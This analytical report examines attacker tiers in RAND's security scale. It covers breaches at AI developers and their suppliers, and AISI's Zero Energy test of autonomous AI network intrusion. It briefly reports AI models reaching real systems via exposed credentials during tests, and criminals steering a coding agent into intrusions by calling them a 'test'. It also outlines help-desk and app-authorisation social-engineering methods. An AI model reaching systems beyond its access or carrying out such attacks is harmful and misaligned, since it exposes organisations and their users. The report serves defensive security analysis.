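The clearest personal link between Lapsus$ and later groups is Kurtaj's co-defendant, Thalha Jubair. He went on to join Scattered Spider, an English-speaking group whose members often pose as employees or contractors to deceive help desks. Jubair and another member, Owen Flowers, pleaded guilty in June 2026 over the attack on Transport for London. A court sentenced both to years in prison the following month (Fadilpašić, 2026, *Teenage TfL hackers sentenced to years in prison following Scattered Spider attacks*).

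Scattered Spider overlapped with Lapsus$ rather than simply replacing it. According to Krebs on Security's *Scattered Spider*, a collection of its articles on the group, a senior member admitted a role in text-message phishing carried out in the summer of 2022, when Lapsus$ was still active. Scattered Spider's members were also young. Krebs on Security's *UK Arrests Four in ‘Scattered Spider’ Ransom Group* (2025) reported that British police arrested four people aged 17 to 20 in July 2025 over attacks on the retailers Marks & Spencer, Harrods and Co-op. The security firm Group-IB considers Scattered Spider a decentralised collective of independent clusters, according to Mascellino's *Scattered Spider’s Structure More Like a Cybercrime Collective* (2026).

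In August 2025, a Telegram channel appeared whose name combined those of Scattered Spider, Lapsus$ and ShinyHunters, a data-theft group active since 2020. Krebs on Security's *Meet Rey, the Admin of ‘Scattered Lapsus$ Hunters’* (2025) described the new group as probably a merger of the three, whose members had long shared chat channels. The security firm LevelBlue considers it a temporary alliance, not a merger. That view fits the evidence better, since at least one other group, Crimson Collective, joined for a single extortion campaign that October. An alliance like this has no stable headcount, so it is even harder to place in RAND's classes than Lapsus$ was.

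A leak site also appeared under the name Lapsus$ alone. SOCRadar's *Ransomware Intelligence* (2026) first recorded it in March 2026 and had counted 24 listed victims by June. Some press reports treated its operators as the group from 2022. But Searchlight Cyber said that someone using the name in a feud between rival hacking forums was posing as the old group. Anyone can adopt the name, so it is weak evidence of who ran the site.

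In July 2026, the site's operators announced that Lapsus$ was disbanding. Lenta.ru's *Группировка Lapsus$* (2026) reports their claim that they had collected many seven-figure ransoms and met their financial goals. They also said they had sold all the data from one victim, the AI data contractor Mercor, to Chinese companies, and offered it to one more buyer for $150,000. These claims are unverified and hard to reconcile. People with millions in ransoms would have had little need for another $150,000, and SOCRadar had already listed the Mercor data as published.

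The wider alliance remained active after the announcement. ShinyHunters' leak site kept listing victims until mid-October, and the FBI investigated the group's alleged role in a theft of FBI employee data. Police in Jordan detained a teenager known as Rey, an alleged key figure (Greig, 2026, *Alleged ShinyHunters member reportedly detained in Jordan, assisting law enforcement*). Dutch police arrested another suspect, and The Jerusalem Post's *FBI arrests another hacker connected to ShinyHunters, Patel says* reported a third arrest.

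Impostors then advertised mostly old stolen data as new, according to ThreatRoundup's *Cyble Sorts the Real ShinyHunters From the Copycats* (2026), which summarises research by the security firm Cyble. Cyble attributed a new leak site, opened on 23 November, to the real group, partly because the site's operators held cryptographic keys that the group had used since 2020. A criminal's announcement is therefore a poor basis for counting breaches unless the victim or someone else confirms it.

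### From help desks to cloud software

Lapsus$ phoned help desks and pretended to be employees. By 2025, its successors were also impersonating help desk staff in calls to employees. They mainly targeted customer data that companies kept with Salesforce, which makes cloud software for managing sales and customer records.

Google Threat Intelligence Group's *The Cost of a Call* (2025) describes the method. A caller posing as IT support sends an employee to the Salesforce page for connecting outside apps and reads out a code to enter there. The code links the company's account to an app the caller controls, often a modified version of Salesforce's bulk data transfer tool. The caller can then copy any records the employee's permissions allow. In some cases, the extortion demand came only months later.

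A hardware key might not prevent this, because the employee approves the connection on Salesforce's real site. A company can limit who may connect new apps and watch for bulk downloads. In one case Google Threat Intelligence Group described, the victim cut off access after the thief had taken only about 10 percent of the data.

The same kind of attack worked on Google itself in June 2025. The intruders copied contact details and notes about small and medium-sized businesses from one of its Salesforce databases before Google cut them off. Google described the data as basic and largely public. Axios' *Google says hackers breached one of its databases* (2025) attributed the theft to ShinyHunters, but Google tracks the thieves separately from the people who sent the extortion demands, and only the extortionists consistently used that name.

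Callers changed their story again in January 2026. They told employees that the company was updating its MFA settings, sent them to fake login pages that captured their passwords and codes, and registered their own devices for MFA, according to Krebs on Security (2026). Phishing-resistant MFA should defeat this version of the attack.

Attackers could reach many companies at once through software suppliers. In August 2025, Salesforce blocked Drift from connecting to its platform after a security incident at Drift's maker, the software company Salesloft (Krebs on Security, 2025).

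The alliance also recruited insiders, on different terms from those Lapsus$ had advertised. In November 2025, it offered employees a share of any ransom their employer paid. An attacker needs no money to make that offer, which weakens the link between budget and bribery in RAND's scores. Around the same time, the security company CrowdStrike fired an employee for allegedly sharing screenshots of internal systems. Nobody has published how many people accepted such offers.

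### Intrusions at AI developers

In early 2023, an intruder got into an online forum where OpenAI employees discussed their latest work, and took details about the design of the company's AI technology. The New York Times reported this in July 2024, citing two people familiar with the incident. *OpenAI Secrets Stolen in 2023 After Internal Forum Was Hacked* (Jackson, 2024) reports that the intruder did not reach the systems where OpenAI builds and keeps its models. None of the coverage explained how the intruder got in.

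OpenAI's executives told staff and the board about the breach in April 2023 but did not tell the public or the police, according to Fox Business' *Hacker accessed OpenAI's internal AI details in 2023 breach*. Verdict reported that they believed the intruder was a private individual with no ties to a foreign government. This was the company's own judgement, unsupported by any police investigation, and OpenAI did not immediately comment when Carrier Management (2024) carried the Reuters story. Even so, the case closely matches what RAND's experts feared for algorithmic insights, because the valuable material was in employees' conversations.

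The NovelAI case is older and less well documented. In November 2022, NovelAI's owner, Anlatan, sent Google a takedown notice over the unlawful distribution of leaked checkpoint files, which hold a model's weights. A user's post on Hugging Face, *anything-v3.0 DMCA著作権法侵害の疑い*, reproduces the notice. It is good evidence that weights leaked, but not of how they leaked.

A hacker also stole source code from Suno, which makes an AI music generator. The code showed how the company had collected millions of songs for training, according to 404 Media's *Hack Reveals Suno AI Music Generator Scraped YouTube, Deezer, and Genius*. The hacker told 404 Media that they got in with one employee's credentials, stolen with the help of a worm called Shai-Hulud. The worm, a type of malware that spreads by itself, travelled through packages, which are ready-made pieces of code that programmers build into their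 own software.

Suno confirmed an intrusion in November 2025 but described it as limited. In a statement quoted in Engadget's *A hacker accessed Suno source code*, the company said the incident mainly involved outdated code and exposed no sensitive personal information. The hacker claimed to have customers' email addresses, phone numbers and some payment details. Some customers in a sample confirmed to 404 Media that they had signed up with their phone numbers, so the hacker probably had some real customer data.

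In May 2026, a related attack reached OpenAI and the French developer Mistral. A criminal group called TeamPCP exploited weaknesses in the way TanStack, a popular set of free software tools, published its packages. The group released 84 malicious files across 42 packages, according to SecurityWeek's *OpenAI Hit by TanStack Supply Chain Attack*. Programmers who downloaded them installed malware that searched for passwords and keys.

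The malware infected two OpenAI employees' devices and accessed some of the internal code repositories those employees could open. OpenAI's *Our response to the TanStack npm supply chain attack* (2026) reported that the attackers copied only a limited amount of credential material. The company found no evidence that they had reached customer data, production systems or intellectual property.

But the repositories also held certificates for signing OpenAI's apps on Windows, Apple and Android devices. In 2022, other criminals had used certificates stolen from Nvidia to sign malware. OpenAI replaced its certificates and found no malware signed with the old ones.

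After an earlier incident, OpenAI had begun to introduce settings that make a device wait before it accepts a newly published package, which helps because other people often find malicious packages quickly. The two infected devices did not have those settings yet, and OpenAI says the settings would have stopped them from downloading the malware.

The attackers gained control of more at Mistral, where the worm used an affected developer's device to publish malicious versions of the company's packages for connecting customers' software to its models. Mistral (2026) reported that each of the two sets stayed online for roughly three hours. One set could not run because it referred to a missing file, but the other could steal credentials from customers who used it.

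TeamPCP then offered to sell 450 of Mistral's repositories for up to $25,000, and threatened to publish them if nobody bought them within a week. It said they contained about 5 gigabytes of code for training, testing and running models. According to TechRadar's *Hackers threaten to leak Mistral files online*, Mistral confirmed that the attackers had compromised a code management system, but said they had not reached its core repositories or research environments. TeamPCP's and Mistral's statements could both be true if staff kept useful research code outside the core repositories.

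### Intrusions through suppliers

Mixpanel, which analysed how people used OpenAI's website for software developers, discovered a break-in on 8 or 9 November 2025. The intruders had used a phishing text message, according to SiliconANGLE (2025). They exported names, email addresses, approximate locations and similar details of some OpenAI users. According to OpenAI's *What to know about a recent Mixpanel security incident* (2025), they did not get passwords, API keys (the codes that let software use a model), conversations or payment details. OpenAI stopped using Mixpanel. The stolen data was of little value for research but could help someone write convincing phishing messages to people who build software on OpenAI's models.

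Mercor was a more serious case because it recruits experts to produce training data for customers that include Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta. In March 2026, TeamPCP planted credential-stealing code in LiteLLM, a free package that connects software to AI services. The attackers had compromised Trivy, a security scanner, five days earlier, according to TechInformed. Mercor confirmed that it was "one of thousands of companies" affected (Nolan, 2026, *Mercor, a $10 billion AI startup that works with companies including OpenAI*).

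Someone using the Lapsus$ name then claimed to have up to 4 terabytes of Mercor's data. The claimed data included 939 gigabytes of source code, according to the SANS Internet Storm Center (2026). Samples posted online appeared to include Slack messages, internal support tickets and videos of contractors talking to Mercor's AI systems. Security researchers thought TeamPCP had begun to work with Lapsus$, which may explain how the data changed hands. In its early statements, Mercor confirmed the break-in but not the theft. Its spokesperson did not immediately answer questions from The Record about the Lapsus$ claims.

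Meta suspended its work with Mercor, according to the OECD's *Supply Chain Attack on LiteLLM Exposes AI Data, Disrupts Industry Partnerships* (2026), an automated summary in the organisation's incident database. Suspending a contractor doesn't take back what it already knew about the developer's training methods.

Information from the Mercor breach apparently helped a different group within weeks. In April 2026, Anthropic gave about 40 companies access to Claude Mythos Preview, a model it considered too dangerous for general release because of its skill at finding security flaws. Members of a private Discord chat, one of whom worked for an Anthropic contractor, began using the model the day it was announced. Citing Bloomberg, Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reports in *A group of users leaked Anthropic’s AI model Mythos* that the group guessed the model's online location by combining that member's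 access with details of Anthropic's past practices leaked in the Mercor breach.

Gizmodo reported that Bloomberg checked the claim by watching a live demonstration and examining screenshots. Anthropic confirmed only that it was investigating a report of unauthorised access through a vendor's systems. It had found no evidence that its core systems were affected, according to The Next Web's *Unauthorized users gained access to Anthropic’s restricted Mythos AI model*. The group reportedly did not use the model for cyberattacks.

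Anthropic can cut off an attacker who uses a model through an account by closing the account, which wouldn't stop someone who had stolen the model. Attackers with little money may still prefer using an account, since the developer pays for the servers. Anthropic's ASL-3 promise covers only weights, so it doesn't apply to this kind of use.

GitHub, the Microsoft-owned service where many companies store their code, confirmed another large theft in May 2026. An employee installed a malicious extension for a code editor, which gave the attackers access to about 3,800 of GitHub's internal repositories. TeamPCP claimed responsibility and asked for at least $50,000. According to VentureBeat, GitHub found the claim broadly consistent with its investigation so far. GitHub did not report that the attackers reached customers' private code, which would be the greater danger for an AI developer. GitHub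 is a supplier to AI developers only in a broad sense, so this case is weaker evidence about them than Mercor's.

### The cases side by side

The table groups the ten cases by what is known about the attacker's methods. "Poisoned software" means the attacker hid malware in something a programmer would normally install.

| Case | Attacker's apparent means | Route | Asset reached | Confirmation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
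| OpenAI forum, 2023 | One private individual, in executives' opinion | Unknown | Research discussions | Anonymous sources in the New York Times |
| Suno, 2025 | One hacker, as far as is known | Poisoned software, according to the hacker | Source code; some customer data | Suno, for the code |
| Claude Mythos Preview, 2026 | Small online group | Insider at a vendor | Use of a restricted model | Bloomberg; Anthropic said it was investigating |
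| Google, 2025 | Criminal group of unknown size | Identity: phone call to an employee | Business contact details | Google |
| Mercor, 2026 | TeamPCP, then someone using the Lapsus$ name | Poisoned software | Up to 4 terabytes claimed | Mercor, for the break-in |
| OpenAI code, 2026 | TeamPCP, size unknown | Poisoned software | Credentials; signing certificates exposed | OpenAI |
| Mistral, 2026 | TeamPCP, size unknown | Poisoned software | Code system; 450 repositories claimed | Mistral, for the system |
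| GitHub, 2026 | Probably TeamPCP | Poisoned software | About 3,800 internal repositories | GitHub |
| Mixpanel, 2025 | Unknown | Vendor, through a phishing text | Details of OpenAI users | OpenAI |
| NovelAI, 2022 | Unknown | Unknown | Model weights | Owner's takedown notice |

Half the cases involved poisoned software, and TeamPCP was probably behind four of those five. One group therefore accounts for much of the pattern, and another group could easily have produced a different one. None of the attackers is known to have phoned an AI developer's help desk, the method most closely associated with Lapsus$.

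### How far the cases support the worry

The worry about attackers with modest means looks justified for research secrets and suppliers. A lone intruder apparently read OpenAI's research discussions, and a few people in a chat group used a model that Anthropic had tried to restrict to selected companies. Neither case seems to have required a budget close to that of OC3, RAND's class for crime syndicates and insiders.

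TeamPCP is harder to assign to a tier. Its members, who poisoned Trivy, LiteLLM and TanStack, understood how programmers build and publish software, and security firms counted at least seven waves of the group's worm between March and May 2026. RAND's experts thought attacks through the services and equipment a company uses were much more feasible for OC3 than for OC2, the lone professional. That suggests TeamPCP is OC3, but nobody has published the group's size or spending.

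The group could spread whatever it spent over many victims. If it had used OC3's full $1 million on one campaign that reached 1,000 companies, the cost would have been $1,000 per company, which is the budget ceiling for an amateur attack. RAND's classes fit poorly when a single operation reaches a thousand companies and the attackers decide afterwards which ones are worth stealing from.

Someone with no hacking skill could have bought Mistral's code for $25,000 or less, if TeamPCP's description was honest. That is more than OC2's budget but only a fortieth of OC3's. The low asking price may mean that the code was not worth much, and no sale has been confirmed.

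For weights, the cases offer much less support. NovelAI's leak shows that model files can leak from a small company, but a frontier developer has far larger files and usually stronger barriers. OpenAI said its 2026 intruders got only credentials, and the 2023 intruder reportedly never reached the systems that hold its models. This fits the view that code and conversations are easier to steal than weights, but it doesn't show how well the barriers around the weights would hold, because none of these attackers is known to have tried to get past them.

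Several of the failures were basic. The Mythos group could guess where a restricted model was, and OpenAI's defence had not reached two devices. These details suggest that victims had not fully implemented the measures the scale already calls for. Mercor's case is different, because Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta could each have met a high security level internally and still depended on a package chosen by a contractor. RAND's SL3 rule for vendors would help only if the developer checked the contractor's software as well as its policies.

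### What the public record leaves out

Ten cases are too few to estimate how often such attacks succeed, and victims mostly decided for themselves what to disclose. The public learned of OpenAI's forum breach 15 months after staff did, and of the breach at Suno about eight months after the company discovered it. Mercor said the LiteLLM attack had affected thousands of companies, yet the SANS Internet Storm Center counted Mercor as the first to publicly acknowledge being harmed by TeamPCP's campaign.

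The record also over-represents attackers who publicise their thefts. TeamPCP and the various users of the Lapsus$ name advertised theirs, which forced companies to respond. A criminal who quietly sold a training method to one buyer might never appear in the record. The cases also include no Chinese developers, although several train highly capable models and criminals have probably targeted at least one of them.

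State operations are the largest gap in the evidence. David Lindner, a security executive at Contrast Security, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that if a random Discord group could get into Mythos, China had already done so. His reasoning fits RAND's cumulative classes, but it supports only the claim that a capable state could have got in. Lindner offered no evidence that one did, and a state that succeeded would have strong reasons to hide it for years.

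A group that wanted fame or a ransom would probably have announced a theft of frontier weights within days. The absence of any known theft is therefore better evidence that groups like Lapsus$ have not stolen weights than that states have not.

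## Does AI lift unskilled attackers into higher tiers?

RAND's classes assume that skill is expensive. Ten experienced professionals want months of pay or a share of the proceeds, so an attacker with little money usually has little skill to draw on. If an AI model can do much of the professionals' work for a few hundred dollars, budget no longer limits skill in the same way. A lone attacker would still have the headcount and money of OC1, the amateur class, but could do some of what the scale first attributes to OC3.

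The definitions leave it unclear where an unskilled attacker with a strong AI model belongs, because they classify operations by capability but describe the reference attackers mainly by their resources. A security team that goes by resources would put one person with $1,000 and a strong model in OC1, while a team that goes by what the operation can do might put the same person two classes higher.

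### The December 2026 test

The best evidence that AI can supply this skill is *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy*, published on 1 December 2026 by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models. Zero Energy is a cyber range, a simulated network in which a model has to plan and carry out a whole attack without human help.

The Zero Energy range imitates the office network of a fictional company that does sensitive commercial research, which makes it more relevant to AI developers than most such tests. *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that AISI built it over five months with the security firm SpecterOps, and that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reviewed the design. AISI deliberately left a weak route for models to find in its earlier ranges, but not in this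 one.

| OpenAI model | Runs that succeeded | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | All 11 completed runs | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | All 12 runs | 15.4 hours | $168 |

Both median costs are well under OC1's $1,000 limit, and both median times are within its limit of several days. At its median cost, GPT-6.2 Astra could make five attempts for $1,000.

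Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) describes several ways in which the test was easier than a real attack. AISI switched off the safeguards that OpenAI applies to the public versions. The network had automated security controls, but no staff to watch for intruders and respond. A setup error also gave the models more access to internal systems than AISI intended, so they started roughly where an attacker with a foothold would, though without login credentials. The range was smaller than most company networks and had no cloud systems or real users.

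The extra access matters less for an attacker like Lapsus$ than for most, because such an attacker can buy a foothold on the access market. Someone who spent a few thousand dollars on a foothold and then ran the model would exceed OC1's budget but stay within OC2's $10,000 budget.

The lack of defenders in the test matters more. GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes, while Okta suspended its contractor's account 42 minutes after escalating an alert. A company that reacted as fast as Okta might have stopped every run, if the model had triggered an alert. The test did not measure whether the models could avoid detection.

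The network also had no users for the models to deceive, so the test covers what an attacker does after getting in, not the help desk calls and approval requests that Lapsus$ used to get in. RAND's experts rated OC2 at 3 and OC3 at 5 for expanding access after a first login. On this network, a lone attacker with GPT-6.2 Astra would have earned OC3's rating.

Thesis9 reports that the models also formed and tested hypotheses about the network and built their own tools, which AISI had not seen in its ranges before. Investigators did not see Lapsus$ do this, as the group relied mostly on other people's tools.

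Twelve successes in twelve runs may still overstate how reliable the model is. If the runs were independent, a model with a true success rate of 78 percent would have about a 5 percent chance of succeeding in all twelve. All the runs were also on the same network. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by Irregular, a security firm that tested the model with OpenAI, reports results on a more varied set of tasks. GPT-6 Astra solved 86 of 226 challenges, or 38 percent, compared with 34 for GPT-5.6 Sol. A model can therefore break into one well-built network every time and still fail on most other hard targets.

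The NCSC nonetheless took the result seriously. According to the Korean news report *오픈AI 최신 모델, 홀로 가상 기업망 뚫었다...비용은 단돈 50달러* (정, 2026), the agency judged that the latest models can break into some company networks unaided, given companies' actual level of security.

### Who can get such a model without safeguards

An amateur with $1,000 can't simply buy the model that AISI tested. OpenAI launched GPT-6.2 Astra with tighter limits on risky cybersecurity help and offers a more permissive version only to approved security users. The $168 therefore covers using the model AISI tested, but doesn't account for the cost or difficulty of obtaining it.

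Attackers can avoid this obstacle by using open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, because the developer can't enforce restrictions on a copy it doesn't control. These models are less capable than the best closed models but are improving quickly. In 2025, they were 6 to 10 months behind in AISI's internal tests of cyber ability, and the institute later found narrower gaps. On an older AISI range called The Last Ones, a 32-step attack on a weakly defended network, open models were about seven months behind, according to The Decoder's *open weight models now match frontier cyber performance*.

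Attempts can also be very cheap. A run of 100 million tokens on AISI's ranges cost about $85 with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6, and $46 and $1.19 with the open models GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, respectively. These prices apply whether or not the attempt succeeds, so a model that costs less to run may still cost more per successful intrusion.

If the seven-month lag also held for Zero Energy, an open model would match GPT-6.2 Astra by about June 2027. AISI warns that its results do not predict whether open models will repeat the most recent jumps in ability, so this date could easily be wrong. It is still useful for planning because Anthropic aims to finish most of its current list of security improvements by 1 July 2027, and by then it may face amateurs with much better tools than amateurs had in 2025.

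### How much AI might help each class

Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, tried to put numbers on AI's help for attackers of different classes. They built nine scenarios, each with an attacker from one of RAND's five classes, a type of target and a method. In each scenario, the expected yearly loss depends on four factors:

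expected loss = number of attackers × attempts per attacker × chance of success × damage per success

The model takes the steps of an attack from MITRE ATT&CK, a widely used catalogue of what attackers do, and assumes that the attack fails if any step fails. It therefore multiplies the chances of success at each step, so modest help at each one can compound. In an invented example, an attacker with a 60 percent chance at each of five steps completes the attack 8 percent of the time. If AI raises each chance to 80 percent, the attacker succeeds 33 percent of the time, about four times as often.

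Murray and colleagues first estimated each factor without AI, using incident data and expert review. They then asked how the factors would change if attackers had an AI that could complete particular tasks from two tests, Cybench (40 hacking puzzles) and BountyBench (40 real software flaws). For one scenario, ransomware against small companies, nine human experts gave estimates, discussed their disagreements and revised their answers. Each expert had to make 50 estimates, covering ten factors at five levels of AI ability, so for the other scenarios the researchers used an AI model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, to play the role of five different experts. A human specialist checked the model's answers for implausible values.

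They combined the estimates in a simulation that drew random values from each estimator's range. The results below compare attackers using the best AI of October 2025 with attackers who had no useful AI.

| Scenario | Expected loss | Chance of success | Number of attacks or attackers |
|---|---|---|---|
| OC1: phishing | Largest rise of the nine | Up | Among the two largest rises |
| OC2: data theft with bought logins | Up | No improvement | Among the two largest rises |
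| OC3: ransomware, small companies | Up | Up | More attackers |
| OC3: ransomware, large companies | Down | Up | Little change in attackers |
| OC5: espionage | Down | No improvement | Fewer attacks |

Expected losses rose in seven of the nine scenarios and fell in two. Apart from the large rise for phishing, AI did not consistently help weak attackers more than strong ones, or the reverse. The falls partly reflect the AI estimators' view that the tools of the time would hinder skilled attackers. They are also partly an artefact, because the estimators gave narrower ranges than the original data, which pulled some averages down.

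The scenario closest to Lapsus$ is OC2 data theft, in which the attacker buys logins and then steals data for extortion. In that scenario, AI increased the number of attacks but not each attack's chance of success. This is plausible for the entry step, because a stolen password works equally well regardless of the attacker's skill. However, if many attackers already target a company, more attempts can increase its risk as much as better attempts would.

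Across the scenarios, the attack steps that gained most from AI were getting in, running malicious code and causing the final damage. The detailed results also include moving between systems and gaining higher privileges among these steps. The gains varied between scenarios, and in some the estimated chance of getting in fell.

The human and AI estimators' probabilities differed by only 6 percent on average, but the AI's estimates of quantities, such as the number of attackers, were up to 70 percent lower. For ransomware against small companies, the humans expected a far larger rise in total risk than the AI did, in places more than ten times as large. Murray and colleagues call the results illustrative and advise against using the exact numbers for decisions.

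The estimates also predate the 2026 models. In October 2025, the best AI could solve 55 percent of Cybench and 12.5 percent of BountyBench. The study also estimates expected losses for an AI that can reliably do every task in both tests, and these are significantly higher. Given the Zero Energy results, those higher estimates are probably the better guide to what the strongest models can do.

The study assigns each attacker a fixed class and estimates how much more harm that attacker does with AI, so it does not directly answer whether AI could move an attacker from, say, OC1 to OC3. The closest it came was testing whether AI lets the same attackers take on larger targets. For ransomware, it found no clear sign of this, since AI led to many more successful attacks on small companies but only slightly more on large ones. For sabotage of infrastructure by OC4 attackers, the results were mixed.

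### What criminals have done with it

Criminals have used AI agents in real break-ins, but the attackers in the best-described case could already break in. IBTimes UK's *Russian-Speaking Hackers Told Cursor AI It Was a 'Test'* (2026) reports that the operators of the Aurora ransomware used the AI agent in Cursor, a programming tool, in attacks on seven companies, with 28 documented sessions in April and May 2026. They brought in the agent after gaining access to the networks, the same stage that Zero Energy tested. The case shows that AI can save criminals work, but it is weak evidence that AI can turn a beginner into a capable intruder.

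The NCSC's statements suggest that such use is growing. In September, *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, 2026) reported that nobody had yet seen attacks rise in step with the record number of software fixes. By late November, the agency had observed "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September, according to *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026). The agency blamed ready-made attack frameworks, written for security testing, which criminals combine with cheap open models or with illegally resold access to closed ones. Some of the rise may reflect investigators getting better at recognising AI's part in an attack.

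The NCSC added that none of the weaknesses these attackers exploited were new, and that the agents' tools provide "no new capability the typical threat actor would have access to". This suggests AI has mainly made familiar attacks faster and cheaper. But it could still give attackers at the bottom of the scale new capabilities, since what is routine for a typical criminal may be far beyond an amateur.

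AI models also use the kind of openings Lapsus$ used. During security tests in the summer of 2026, some models built by OpenAI, Meta, Google and Anthropic reached real systems, mostly by basic means such as reusing exposed credentials.

Deception is harder to judge from this evidence. Zero Energy had no users to deceive, and Murray and colleagues lacked a suitable test of social engineering, so they extrapolated from hacking tasks. Their largest estimated gain was for OC1 phishing, where their measurements were least relevant. The AI estimators justified that estimate by pointing out that models could already write personalised emails and collect information about a target.

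With a convincing synthetic voice, a group like Lapsus$ might not need to hire fluent callers. But AI has less room to raise attackers' ratings for social engineering than for technical methods. RAND's experts already gave OC1 a 3 and OC2 a 4 out of 5 for social engineering, so even a perfect AI caller could raise OC1's score by only two points and OC2's by one. OC2 scores only 2 for finding and using individual zero-days, which leaves room for a three-point increase.

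### What still works against AI-assisted attackers

A hardware key defeats a fake login site no matter how well written the email that led the employee there. A 24-hour delay on password resets works equally well against a cloned voice and a real one. Training staff to notice odd wording or an unconvincing caller is much more likely than either of these controls to lose its value.

Murray and colleagues' model multiplies the chances of success at each step, so one strong barrier can keep the overall chance low. Suppose, with invented figures, that a company's login procedures give an attacker a 2 percent chance of getting in, and that AI raises the chance at each of the four later steps to 95 percent. The attacker still succeeds less than 2 percent of the time.

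This holds only if every attack has to pass through the login. The models in AISI's test took over the network without credentials, so a company with perfect logins still has to deal with flaws in its software. Defenders benefit from AI here too. *UK faces 'unprecedented rise' in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (Martin, 2026) reports that Richard Horne, the NCSC's chief executive, said AI helps find and fix flaws faster than ever. Large technology providers were fixing hundreds of flaws in a single update, and the Linux kernel project had fixed more than a thousand in a month.

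A fix protects only the companies that install it, and attackers can study it to find the flaw in systems that haven't been updated. RAND's SL1 allows up to two weeks to install most updates, which seems long against an attacker whose model can work through a network overnight.

Dave Chismon, a senior NCSC official, argued in September that defenders can't yet use AI as freely as attackers. One likely reason is that an attacker loses little if an AI agent crashes a server, while a company that lets an agent shut down accounts or change settings may disrupt its own business. The case study *When AI Leaves the Lab* describes how the British government is trying out frontier models for its cyber defence.

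AI developers may be better placed than most companies to defend themselves, because they have their strongest models before anyone else does. They can use an unreleased model to find and fix weaknesses in their own networks before criminals have anything comparable. But this advantage lasts only as long as their models are stronger than the ones attackers can get.

### Should tiers measure ability instead?

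OpenAI already rates its models' cyber abilities by what they can accomplish, regardless of who uses them. A model reaches the top level, Critical, if it can find and exploit zero-days in many hardened, critical systems without human help, or if it can devise and carry out a new kind of attack on a hardened target given only a broad goal. AISI says its results support OpenAI's judgement that both Astra models meet this threshold.

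Such a definition has the advantage of being testable. A developer could promise to withstand any attacker who can solve a range like Zero Energy, and the promise would mean the same thing whether the attacker was a teenager with a laptop or a team of ten. The definition would also avoid the problem of classifying a group like Lapsus$, whose headcount and budget fit different classes.

Ability is much harder to observe in people than in models, however. A company can't test a criminal group, so it would have to infer the group's ability from its past successes, which brings back the circular reasoning of ranking attackers by their results. The scale also measures things AI can't give an attacker, such as a state's legal powers, a physical presence in a building or decades of accumulated access, so resources remain a reasonable way to separate OC4 and OC5 from the classes below.

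The case for change is strongest at OC3, which includes both skilled crime syndicates without inside access and disloyal employees who lack the syndicates' skill. A capable AI agent could supply that skill to an employee, or to a lone outsider who bribes an employee for access. RAND did not intend its OC3 ratings to describe one person who can do everything the class covers.

A less drastic change would keep the five classes and specify which AI each reference attacker has. OC1 might have the best open model, OC3 a strong closed model obtained through illegal resellers, and OC5 a stolen or home-built frontier model. Experts would then rate the 38 attack methods again. The ratings for bribery and for placing a candidate in a job might hardly change, but those for exploiting software flaws and moving inside a network probably would. If AI brought a method within an amateur's reach, the defences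 against it would move down to SL1.

The ratings would need frequent revision. GPT-5.6 Sol, released in July 2026, failed every attempt at Zero Energy, but a model released in November succeeded every time. RAND's original process of interviews and workshops is too slow to keep up with such changes. Tests like AISI's could update the ratings for technical methods after each major release, while the experts judge bribery, deception and the attackers' willingness to take risks.
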